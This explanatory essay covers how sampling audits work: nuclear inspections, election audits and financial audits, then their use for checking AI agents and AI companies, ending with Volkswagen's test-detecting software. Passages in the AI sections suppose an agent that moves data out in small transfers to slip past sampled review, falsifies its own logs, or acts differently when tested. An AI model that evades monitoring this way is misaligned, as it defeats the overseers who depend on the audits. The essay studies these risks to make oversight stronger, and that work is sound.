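Someone who knows a secret trigger phrase can do harm with a single request. But a government that wants a bomb's worth of plutonium from an inspected store, or a hacker who wants to reverse a large election, usually has to tamper with many items, so a random sample has a good chance of including one of them. Nuclear inspectors and election officials have designed their audits around this. They also assume that an opponent knows the sampling plan and will choose the theft or fraud that is hardest to detect under it.

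### How many canisters a bomb takes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert material from civil nuclear plants to weapons. Plant operators declare what they hold, and inspectors measure a random sample of items against the declarations. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues point out in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (2021) that inspectors cannot verify every item with perfect sensitivity. Inspectors therefore aim for a chance of early detection high enough to deter diversion.

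Nuclear inspectors plan their samples around the "significant quantity". The IAEA's glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during processing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Suppose a diverter has emptied d of the N canisters in a store, and inspectors check n of them at random. By the finite-population reasoning set out earlier, they miss all d with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If β is the chance of a miss that they are willing to accept, they need

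n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

checks. This is the formula in an IAEA statistical manual, where d is the significant quantity divided by the contents of one item. A single emptied canister in the sample counts as a detection.

If the store has 200 canisters with 1 kg of plutonium in each, the diverter must empty eight. About 50 checks then give the inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one. If each canister held 8 kg, emptying one would be enough, and the inspectors would need 180 checks for the same 90%.

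The manual's example is a stock of 360 items that hold 0.375 kg each. A diverter would have to empty about 21 of them, so 48 checks give a 95% chance of detection. The formula is an approximation, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that it gives at most three more checks than the exact calculation in the cases that matter to inspectors.

The choice of 8 kg has a much larger effect. The IAEA's advisers first proposed numerical goals in 1977, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), an American think tank that considers the goals too lax. A 2025 NPEC slide presentation calls the significant quantities "overly generous". If 4 kg were enough for a bomb, the diverter would need only four of the 1 kg canisters, and 50 checks would detect the theft 69% of the time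 instead of 90%. Unequal canisters cause a similar problem, because a diverter can pick the fullest ones. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models a diverter who takes everything from as few items as possible.

### Taking a little from many canisters

A diverter who knows the formula can take 40 g from each of the 200 canisters instead of emptying any. This also yields 8 kg, and every canister in the sample will still be nearly full.

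A quick check will not reveal this. One example in the manual is tipping a container to see whether it weighs roughly what it should, which might reveal a theft only if half the contents are gone. Counting the neutrons that plutonium emits is more informative. Inspectors can also send a small sample of the material to the agency's laboratory in Austria for chemical analysis. They use crude methods on many items and accurate ones on a few. This works because a diverter who takes less from each canister has to open more of them. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, shows how to calculate the number of items to check with each instrument.

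For the 200 canisters, suppose the inspectors have three methods. The diverter will try to take slightly less from each canister than the cruder methods can detect, and this determines how many canisters he must open. The manual's formula then gives the checks needed for a 90% chance of detection:

| Method | Smallest theft it reliably detects | Canisters the diverter must open to get past the cruder methods | Checks needed |
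|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping the canister | 500 g | 8 | 50 |
| Instrument accurate to 5% | 200 g | 16 | 27 |
| Instrument accurate to 1% | 40 g | 40 | 12 |

If the diverter takes less than 40 g from each of 200 canisters, he cannot collect 8 kg. Mixing the methods doesn't help him either. If he empties four canisters and takes half the contents of eight others, the inspectors have about a 68% chance of detecting each part of the theft and a 90% chance of detecting at least one.

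Small thefts are harder to detect when the material is not in canisters. In a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, the plutonium moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid. Operators compare the amount in their records with the amount they measure, and the two never match exactly. The IAEA expects this comparison to have a standard error of about 1% at such a plant. If the plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium between stocktakes, a standard error of 1% is about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Taking more measurements reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as a scale that always reads slightly high. According to the manual, systematic errors can make the inspectors' target impossible to reach.

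### Splitting the theft between stores

A diverter can also split the theft across several groups of items. Inspectors sort a plant's material into groups of similar items and set each group's sample size as if the whole significant quantity might be taken from it. If the diverter takes only a third of that quantity from one group, the inspectors' chance of missing the theft there rises from 5% to β^(1/3), or 37%. But they need to find only one emptied item anywhere in the plant to detect the diversion. If the diverter takes a third from each of three groups, the chance of missing all three thefts is 37% × 37% × 37%, which is again 5%.

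The manual tests this on a fuel factory with seven groups of items and three ways of dividing the theft. The chance of missing the theft entirely was between 4.3% and 4.9% each time. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, considered it valuable that the detection probability in the IAEA's approach depends on the total amount falsified, however the diverter distributes it. The manual also treats the problem as a contest in which the diverter picks the theft that is hardest to detect and the inspector picks the samples that limit the damage. This gives almost the same sample sizes, for example 479 items instead of 470 in one group.

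This protection disappears if the inspectors take smaller samples than the formula requires. Bevill and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic figures for a uranium enrichment plant. The plant has 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing four fifths of a significant quantity, and 1,300 other cylinders. Inspectors measure 44 of the enriched cylinders and 93 of the others. The diverter's best plan is to take almost all the uranium in one enriched cylinder and the remaining fifth from the depleted uranium, which the inspectors have an 11.2% chance of detecting. The formula requires them to measure about 420 of the 500 enriched cylinders for a 90% chance of detecting a theft from that group alone.

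### Material that is not on the list

Inspectors draw their sample from the operator's own list. According to the manual, "material not made available for inspection is clearly not safeguarded". The agency's glossary also describes how a government could make the listed items look right by borrowing material from another plant during the inspection, replacing fuel with dummies, falsifying the records or tampering with the inspectors' cameras.

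Inspectors counter some of these tricks with seals and cameras. If a seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, inspectors do not need to measure its contents again.

Undeclared material is a harder problem. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives the agency broader powers. If it finds no sign of undeclared material or activities in a country with such an agreement, it can inspect the declared plants less often. At ordinary power reactors, for example, routine inspections can fall from four a year to one, according to NPEC. Fewer visits may be a sensible use of the agency's staff, since the number of facilities it has to inspect has roughly tripled to more than 900, but confidence in such a country then depends more on the search for hidden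 plants. No sampling formula applies to that search, because nobody has a list of hidden plants to sample from.

### Why inspectors keep the date secret

Inspectors also have to decide when to visit, and a violator who can predict the visits will act between them. Mathematicians have studied this problem as an inspection game, in which each side chooses its best plan knowing that the other is doing the same. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation published an early version in 1962. In it, the inspector has fewer inspections than the violator has chances to cheat, and the violator can see when an inspection has been used.

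In the smallest interesting case there are two days and one inspection. The violator gains one point if he cheats unseen, loses one if the inspector catches him, and gets nothing if he behaves. If the inspector always comes on the same day, he cheats on the other. If she picks the day by tossing a coin, he can wait to see whether she comes on the first day, and cheat on the second only if she has. He then gains a point half the time and never loses one.

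Her best plan is to come on the first day with a probability of one third. If he cheats that day, he wins two times out of three and loses once, for an average gain of a third of a point. If he waits, he has a one in three chance of being able to cheat on the second day without being inspected, which is worth the same. No other plan limits him to a smaller average gain. She should favour the second day because inspecting on the first leaves the second unguarded.

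*Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) solves a more general game with many periods, several inspections and more than one intended violation. It also considers an inspector who publicly commits to a randomised schedule. The violator then knows the odds but not the dates, and he acts legally as long as any inspections remain. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir) also finds that an inspector can gain by announcing her strategy and keeping to it, so only the actual draw needs to be secret.

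### What deterrence assumes

An inspector would rather prevent violations than catch them. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the other side to obey the law. A simple calculation shows how much detection this takes. Suppose a violator gains g if the inspectors miss the violation and loses L if they catch it, and that the detection probability is P. The violation is worth g(1 − P) − LP on average, compared with nothing for behaving. It stops being worthwhile when

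P > g / (g + L).

If a government would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating undetected, inspectors need a detection probability above 50% to deter it. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold falls to 10%. The 11.2% detection probability at the enrichment plant Bevill and colleagues studied would deter a government that stood to lose at least eight times what it could gain.

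False alarms weaken deterrence because operators can be penalized even when they are honest. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter on inspection theory, points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, a shared interest that models of pure conflict leave out. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest operator 5% of the time, and any accusation, right or wrong, brings a loss nine times the gain from an undetected violation. The detection probability needed for deterrence then rises from 10% to 14.5%.

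The threshold also applies only if the violator has a fair idea of P, believes that someone will impose the penalty, and cares about it. A government that expects to finish its bomb before any sanctions take effect may give the penalty little weight. An official who steals material for money may expect to be abroad before he can be punished.

Whether an AI system can meet these conditions is an open question. A developer that catches a model doing harm can retrain it, restrict it or withdraw it. The threat of these measures would deter the model only if they would frustrate its goals and it considered the chance of detection when it acted. A model that does harm because of a flaw in its training, or because it misread an instruction, may not consider that chance at all. The theory applies much better to people who misuse AI agents, since they can lose their accounts, their jobs or their freedom.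 For the model itself, a cautious auditor would credit the audit only with the failures it is likely to find, not with any it might deter.

### How election audits limit risk

In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a machine count of votes by examining randomly chosen paper ballots by hand. They continue until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. *Auditing Elections* defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome, meaning one that a full hand count would reverse. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count. Stark (2023) adds that the audit never changes a correct outcome.

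The 5% applies to the worst case, including fraud by someone who understands the audit. Like the 5% in a zero-failure bound, it describes the method, not the probability that the wrong candidate won.

In the simplest version, ballot polling, auditors look only at the paper ballots. Suppose the machines report that one of two candidates won by 51% to 49%, a margin of 2%. The auditors can use the same betting argument as Zhou and colleagues' adaptive audits. They start with one dollar, multiply it by 1.02 whenever they draw a ballot for the reported winner and by 0.98 whenever they draw one for the loser, and stop when they have 20 dollars. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, they have at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 dollars. If the report is right, getting there takes about 15,000 ballots on average, because a sample from a 51–49 race looks much like a sample from a tie.

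Auditors need far fewer ballots if the machine has recorded how it read each one, because they can compare each ballot they draw with its record. Moving one vote from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two votes, so a false margin of 2% requires errors on at least 1% of the ballots. By the rule of three, 300 ballots without an error would rule out an error rate that high at 95% confidence. A standard method that tolerates a few harmless discrepancies needs about 310.

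The same calculations for other margins, at a 5% risk limit and with accurate reported results, give approximately:

| Reported margin | Fewest wrong ballots per million that could reverse it | Sample for ballot polling | Sample for ballot comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 600 | 60 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 15,000 | 310 |
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 1.5 million | 3,100 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many people voted, unless the sample is a large part of the total. As the margin shrinks, fewer altered ballots can change the outcome, so the audit needs a larger sample. If a single vote decided the election, one altered ballot could reverse the result, and the audit would have to be a full hand count.

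Audits in practice can be much larger. In 2022, officials in Georgia compared hand counts of whole batches of ballots with the machine totals for those batches. Stark reports that they counted more than 231,000 ballot sheets, although the expected sample was about 103,000. He estimates that his own method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300. ONEAudit uses batch totals to create a stand-in record for each ballot, so auditors can sample ballots individually. For a presidential election in California, he estimates a sample of about 70 ballots with ONEAudit and 26,700 with batches.

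A smaller pilot in Kalamazoo, Michigan, in 2018 ended with a measured risk of 3.7%, meaning that if the reported outcome had been wrong, the auditors would have had at most a 3.7% chance of seeing evidence that favoured it so strongly.

Records of individual ballots reduce the amount of counting but take work to produce. In a pilot in Rhode Island, officials estimated that preparing for ballot comparison took about six times as long as the audit itself. The state used ballot polling for its 2020 presidential audit.

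### Paper that the software cannot change

Comparing a machine's count with its own records can't reveal fraud if a hacker has changed both. Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020), a guide from an American group that campaigns for auditable elections, therefore lists paper ballots marked by voters among the requirements for every risk-limiting audit. Election researchers, including the cryptographer Rivest, call a voting system "software-independent" if an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A voter who fills in a ballot by hand creates a record before any software reads it. If a touchscreen machine prints the ballot, the paper is independent only to the extent that voters read it and notice mistakes. Polling places in Georgia use such machines, so even a very large hand count there cannot fully show that the paper matches what voters chose.

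The paper ballots also have to stay as the voters left them. Someone who can get at the boxes overnight can replace ballots until they match a false count, and the audit will then confirm that count. Verified Voting's list includes a secure chain of custody for this reason. It also includes a ballot manifest. *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), a guide from IFES, an organisation that supports elections around the world, describes the manifest as a log of where and how officials have stored the ballots. Auditors draw their sample from the manifest, so they will never open a box that is missing from it.

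The risk limit covers only whether the reported outcome matches the paper ballots. Sampling more ballots can't make up for a broken seal or a missing box, so officials have to investigate those separately before they rely on the 5% limit.

### When one action is enough

Small samples can give nuclear inspections and election audits a high chance of detection because the harm requires many altered items. Inspectors and auditors can also trust what they find, because they compare each declaration or machine record with a physical object that the suspect cannot easily fake. They often have time to act, too. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon parts takes seven to ten days, and that starting from used reactor fuel takes one to three months. Election officials can finish an audit before the result becomes final.

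Some harms that AI agents could cause also require many steps. Suppose an agent tries to smuggle out a confidential file of one terabyte. The company's network limits each session to 100 megabytes of outgoing data, so the agent needs 10,000 sessions. If the company has a million sessions on file, reviewers who read 300 at random have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these. They might not recognise it, because a small transfer looks more innocent than a large one, just as a canister with 40 g missing looks full. Like nuclear operators, the company can also add up the totals, since an extra terabyte of outgoing data may be obvious even if no single transfer is. Limiting what one session can do has the same effect as storing plutonium in small canisters.

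An agent can do other harms in a single action, such as deleting a customer database, publishing a password or paying a fraudster. The probability of detecting such an action is the share of transcripts that the company reads. If it reads 10,000 of its million transcripts, the probability is 1%, which would deter only a violator who stood to lose more than 99 times the possible gain. The money or data may also be gone by the time anyone reads the transcript.

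The record is weaker too, because an agent with access to its own transcript may be able to falsify it. Some actions leave better evidence, such as a bank's record of a payment or a network provider's record of a transfer. If the agent can't alter these outside records, auditors can check transcripts against them, as election auditors check machine counts against paper ballots. But outside records cover only what the agent did to other systems, and they don't show why.

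A company can therefore make sampling more effective before it deploys an agent by limiting what each session can do, so that serious harm requires many sessions, and by keeping records where the agent cannot reach them. If a single action can cause serious harm, as an irreversible payment can, the company needs to check every such action before it takes effect.

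## From financial audits to audits of AI companies

Financial auditors already check the riskiest items one by one and sample the rest. Under *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the US, an auditor should individually examine any item in which a single error could be too large to accept, and may sample the others.

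The amount of error an auditor can accept in an account depends on its tolerable misstatement, which is the most error the account can contain without making the company's financial statements materially wrong, after allowing for errors elsewhere. (An error is material if it is big enough to influence an investor.) Suppose a $1 million account has 1,000 items and a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. The auditor checks every twentieth item and finds that those 50 items are overstated by a total of $3,000. She multiplies by 20 and projects an overstatement of $60,000, which exceeds the limit. A projection of $10,000 would leave a comfortable margin, but $45,000 would be too close to the limit because the true overstatement could easily be higher than the projection.

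### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

In a simple random sample of invoices, a $50 invoice is as likely to be selected as a $50,000 one. In monetary-unit sampling, auditors treat each dollar in the account as an item, so larger invoices are more likely to be selected.

Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $10 million, and the tolerable misstatement is $300,000, or 3%. By the rule of three, if an auditor samples 100 of those dollars and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that no more than 3% of the dollars are wrong. To choose the sample, she picks a random dollar from the first $100,000 and then every 100,000th dollar after it. She checks the whole invoice that contains each chosen dollar, perhaps by writing to the customer. An invoice for $5,000 has a 5% chance of being selected, and one for $100,000 or more is certain to be.

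If every invoice is correct, the upper limit on the overstatement is $300,000 and she can accept the balance. But suppose the company recorded one invoice at $20,000 when the customer owed only $15,000. A quarter of that invoice is overstated, so she assumes that a quarter of the $100,000 it represents is overstated and projects an error of $25,000. The Poisson limit is about 3 for no errors and 4.75 for one, so the upper limit rises by 1.75 times $25,000, to about $344,000. She now has to test more invoices or persuade the company to correct its books.

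The method is good at finding debts that the company has overstated but poor at finding those it has understated. If the company records a $100,000 sale at $1,000, the invoice has a 1% chance of being selected. If it never records the sale, the chance is zero. The PCAOB warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and suggests sampling from another source, such as shipping documents.

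An AI company could sample its agents' payments by value in the same way. Transcripts are harder to weight, because nobody knows how much harm one contains before reading it. The company could weight them by the amount of data sent or the agent's permissions, but an adversary who knew this would do the harm in sessions with low weights.

### What "reasonable assurance" means

Auditors also sample a company's controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. According to the PCAOB, an auditor who wants to rely heavily on such a test might tolerate exceptions in at most 5% of cases. If 59 sampled payments all have approvals, the auditor can be 95% confident that the exception rate is within that limit. Auditors can accept a test this coarse because a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, and because they check the amounts separately.

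The PCAOB doesn't require auditors to use statistical calculations. They may set the sample size by judgement, although the sample should ordinarily be at least about as large as an efficient statistical one. They may also pick items haphazardly, which the plant inspectors' standard warns against.

All this work supports a single opinion, which gives investors "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements contain no material misstatement, whether through error or fraud. PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* describes this as "a high level of assurance", but it is not a number, unlike the risk limit in an election audit. Accounting firms typically plan their samples for 90 to 95% confidence. That figure applies only to a single test of one account or control, and only if the auditor recognises every error she sees.

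Fraud makes that assumption doubtful. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, warns that procedures that detect errors may not detect fraud. A clerk who enters an invoice incorrectly leaves the original in the file, where the auditor can check the entry against it. But a manager who invents a sale can also forge the shipping document, and auditors rarely test whether documents are genuine. A customer who is part of the scheme will confirm the false debt when the auditor writes to him. Senior managers can also override the controls that the auditor has tested. A larger sample solves none of these problems, because any additional fraudulent items it includes will also have false evidence behind them.

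The standard's suggestions for catching fraud rely heavily on surprise checks and physical inspection. Auditors can count cash without warning, or count the stock at every warehouse on the same day. They can open boxes, check whether goods have been stacked around an empty space, and test the purity of perfume.

Nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden, so it is hard to say how often auditors succeed. Some of the best evidence comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which analysed 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own employers. External audits first uncovered about 2% of these frauds, compared with 43% for tips, 15% for internal audits and 13% for reviews by managers. A typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was uncovered, and the perpetrators had tried to conceal the fraud in 89% of cases.

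The 2% is a share of discovered frauds, so it isn't the probability that an external audit will detect one. Many of the frauds were also too small for external auditors to look for. The median loss was $104,000, which would be immaterial at a large company, and only 6% of cases involved falsified financial statements. Even so, an owner who relies on the annual audit to expose a dishonest employee is relying on one of the least common ways such frauds are discovered.

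### Testing every journal entry

Software now lets auditors test a company's whole ledger instead of a sample. The ledger consists of journal entries, which move amounts between accounts. A dishonest manager can use one to disguise an expense as an asset. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine journal entries for signs of fraud because managers can override controls. A program can search every entry for round sums, entries made at midnight, or amounts just below the level that needs a second signature.

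Suppose a ledger has a million entries, 20 of them fraudulent. A program flags 60% of the fraudulent entries and 0.5% of the honest ones, giving the auditors a list of about 5,000 entries, including 12 frauds. If they have time to investigate 100 entries chosen at random from the list, they have about a 21% chance of picking at least one fraud, compared with 0.2% if they chose 100 from the whole ledger. The program raises their chance about a hundredfold, but they are still checking only a sample of the list, and they will never look at the eight frauds it didn't flag.

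The PCAOB points out that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement, because she chose the wrong procedure or didn't recognise what she found. A manager who knows the warning signs can avoid them by posting a false entry during business hours and for an unrounded amount, such as $48,317. An auditor also can't find a debt by searching the ledger if nobody recorded it there.

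About 3% of the frauds in ACFE's cases were first detected by automated transaction monitoring. Some of the victims may not have used such software, so this isn't a fair measure of how well it works, but it doesn't support the idea that checking every transaction has solved the problem.

### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

AI companies have no equivalent of the annual financial audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for the developers of the most capable models. Outside experts with access to confidential information would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

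Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for all such developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. A clean result for a model on sale would therefore be weak evidence about an internal model the auditors never examined.

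At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own claims and look at its risks as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, but Brundage and colleagues think neither is feasible yet. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Until AAL-4 is feasible, a company that has hidden a serious problem for years might pass every audit that can be done.

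AAL-4 would offer more assurance than a financial audit, since the PCAOB accepts that even a properly conducted audit can miss fraud. But that assurance concerns deception by the company. If an AI agent has falsified its own logs, an honest company may give them to the auditors in good faith.

The levels usefully rank audits by access and scope, but they don't give a detection probability. An auditor could have full access and still read too few transcripts to find a rare failure. Brundage and colleagues note that even a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

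### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Later that month they and Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the six companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. That wording does not specify how much the auditor must examine or how likely the audit must be to find a failure. NPR also reports that evaluators have no uniform set of rules.

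Of the two, Anthropic has gone further. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

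OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
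| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

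ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying these assessments support its commitments under the accord. Critics compared the assessments with OpenAI's earlier promise of employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which employees the evaluators meet. thezvi welcomes the work and thinks well of the evaluators, but points out that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

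The terms the two companies have announced cover people, time and access, but not how many transcripts an evaluator must read or what detection probability the work should reach. This matters for one of the claims Apollo is to assess, that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". If the six researchers spent four months only reading, at 50 transcripts a day each, they would get through about 25,000. If those were a random sample from a million and the researchers correctly judged them all harmless, the zero-failure bound would still allow about 120 attempts in the full million.

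In practice auditors will have other work to do, and AI systems will probably do much of the reading, as they did when METR helped to investigate OpenAI's July security incident. One security specialist in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* discusses METR's six researchers at Anthropic. He says that auditors of large organisations make real discoveries in the areas they have time to examine, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He recommends that Anthropic add evaluators as its models improve. That would help, but even a team ten times larger could check only a sample.

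Embedded evaluators can also ask people what they know. More than half of the tips in ACFE's cases came from employees. Someone who has seen a problem can tell an evaluator which week's logs to open, and one such conversation could be more useful than reading 25,000 random transcripts. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. thezvi worries that staff will be cautious because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders.

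### When the key evidence is redacted

METR completed a separate study at Anthropic before the embedded arrangement produced any results. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the increase to the use of AI.

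Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in which thezvi quotes much of METR's report. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's overall conclusions depended on redacted material, but it was free to publish them and to disclose that dependence.

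Readers can still see an estimate from benchmark scores, a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but not most of the evidence METR used to decide whether that estimate was realistic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admits the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence, so another expert might have read it differently.

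Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic itself decided how far it applied.

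There is some reason to trust METR's independence. Earlier in the year, it had reviewed an Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One of its complaints was that Anthropic had drawn too much from a staff survey whose problems included its sample size and question framing.

Confidential evidence is also normal in financial auditing. Investors read a short opinion and never see the auditor's working papers. They can rely on the opinion because published standards define what it means and the PCAOB can inspect the papers. Nobody has those powers over METR's study. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and suggest that unredacted reports go to company boards and in some cases to regulators. With such a body, the public would lose much less from redaction.

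Evidence that a company keeps from the auditors themselves is a more serious problem. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information from METR that it considered too sensitive to share. Under PCAOB rules, financial auditors who can't examine an item in their sample ask whether their conclusion would change if the item were wrong, and if it would, they look for other evidence. By the same reasoning, if an AI company withheld 5,000 of its million transcripts, the auditors could not claim that fewer than 5,000 were harmful, even if they found nothing harmful in the rest.

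### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to look too hard. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl gives the example of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give its top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval, but any penalty for bad ratings was years away, while a strict agency would have lost business immediately. Scholl adds that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

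Some of the new evaluators have similar ties. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for its work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such arrangements. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, both of which it needs for its research. The companies could presumably withdraw both.

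Supporters of private verification think government licences can correct these incentives. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, proposes that the government set safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers who volunteered would receive some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence. Freedman argues that this would keep technical findings separate from political decisions. Verifiers would also compete to develop better tests. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar system, in which the private regulator could also penalise a developer without dropping it as a client.

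California's SB 813, a bill from 2025, takes the same approach. As introduced, it would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems and give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, also from 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. As introduced, neither bill set a sample size or a detection probability.

The threat of losing a licence works only if the authorities can tell a careless verifier from a careful one, and rare failures make that difficult. Suppose two verifiers each have ten clients. Each client of the careless verifier has a 1% chance of a disaster in any year, and each client of the careful one has a 0.5% chance. After five years, the careless verifier has a 61% chance of having had no disasters among its clients, and the careful one has a 78% chance. A licensing authority that waited for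 disasters would therefore learn very little about which verifier was careless.

The authority could instead give verifiers systems with planted failures and see which ones they catch. It could also assign verifiers to developers at random, so that no company could pick a lenient one. Scholl mentions random assignment as part of the solution discussed for the rating agencies, but he objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. But competition for clients can also reward verifiers for being quick and cheap, and the planted failures would still show which verifiers were good at finding problems. Brundage and colleagues would leave companies some choice of auditor but require standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make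 them less dependent on the companies they audit.

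## Systems that recognise the test: Volkswagen's diesel cars and AI models

An auditor with full access and no ties to the company can still get a false result if the system behaves differently during testing. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with fairly simple software. It detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only then, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and breathing problems. The agency's first notice covered about 482,000 cars sold in the US since 2008, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

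This failure affected every car with the software whenever someone drove it normally, so it wasn't rare, and a single measurement on the road could have revealed it. Laboratory tests could not have revealed it, however many cars regulators tested. If they had tested 300 cars in the laboratory and all had passed, they could have claimed with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the cars would fail a laboratory test. The claim would have been true, and testing all 482,000 cars would have made it more precise, but it would not have shown what the cars emitted on the road.

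### Measuring exhaust on the road

Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and hilly country roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid for the work. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed within the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the permitted amount.

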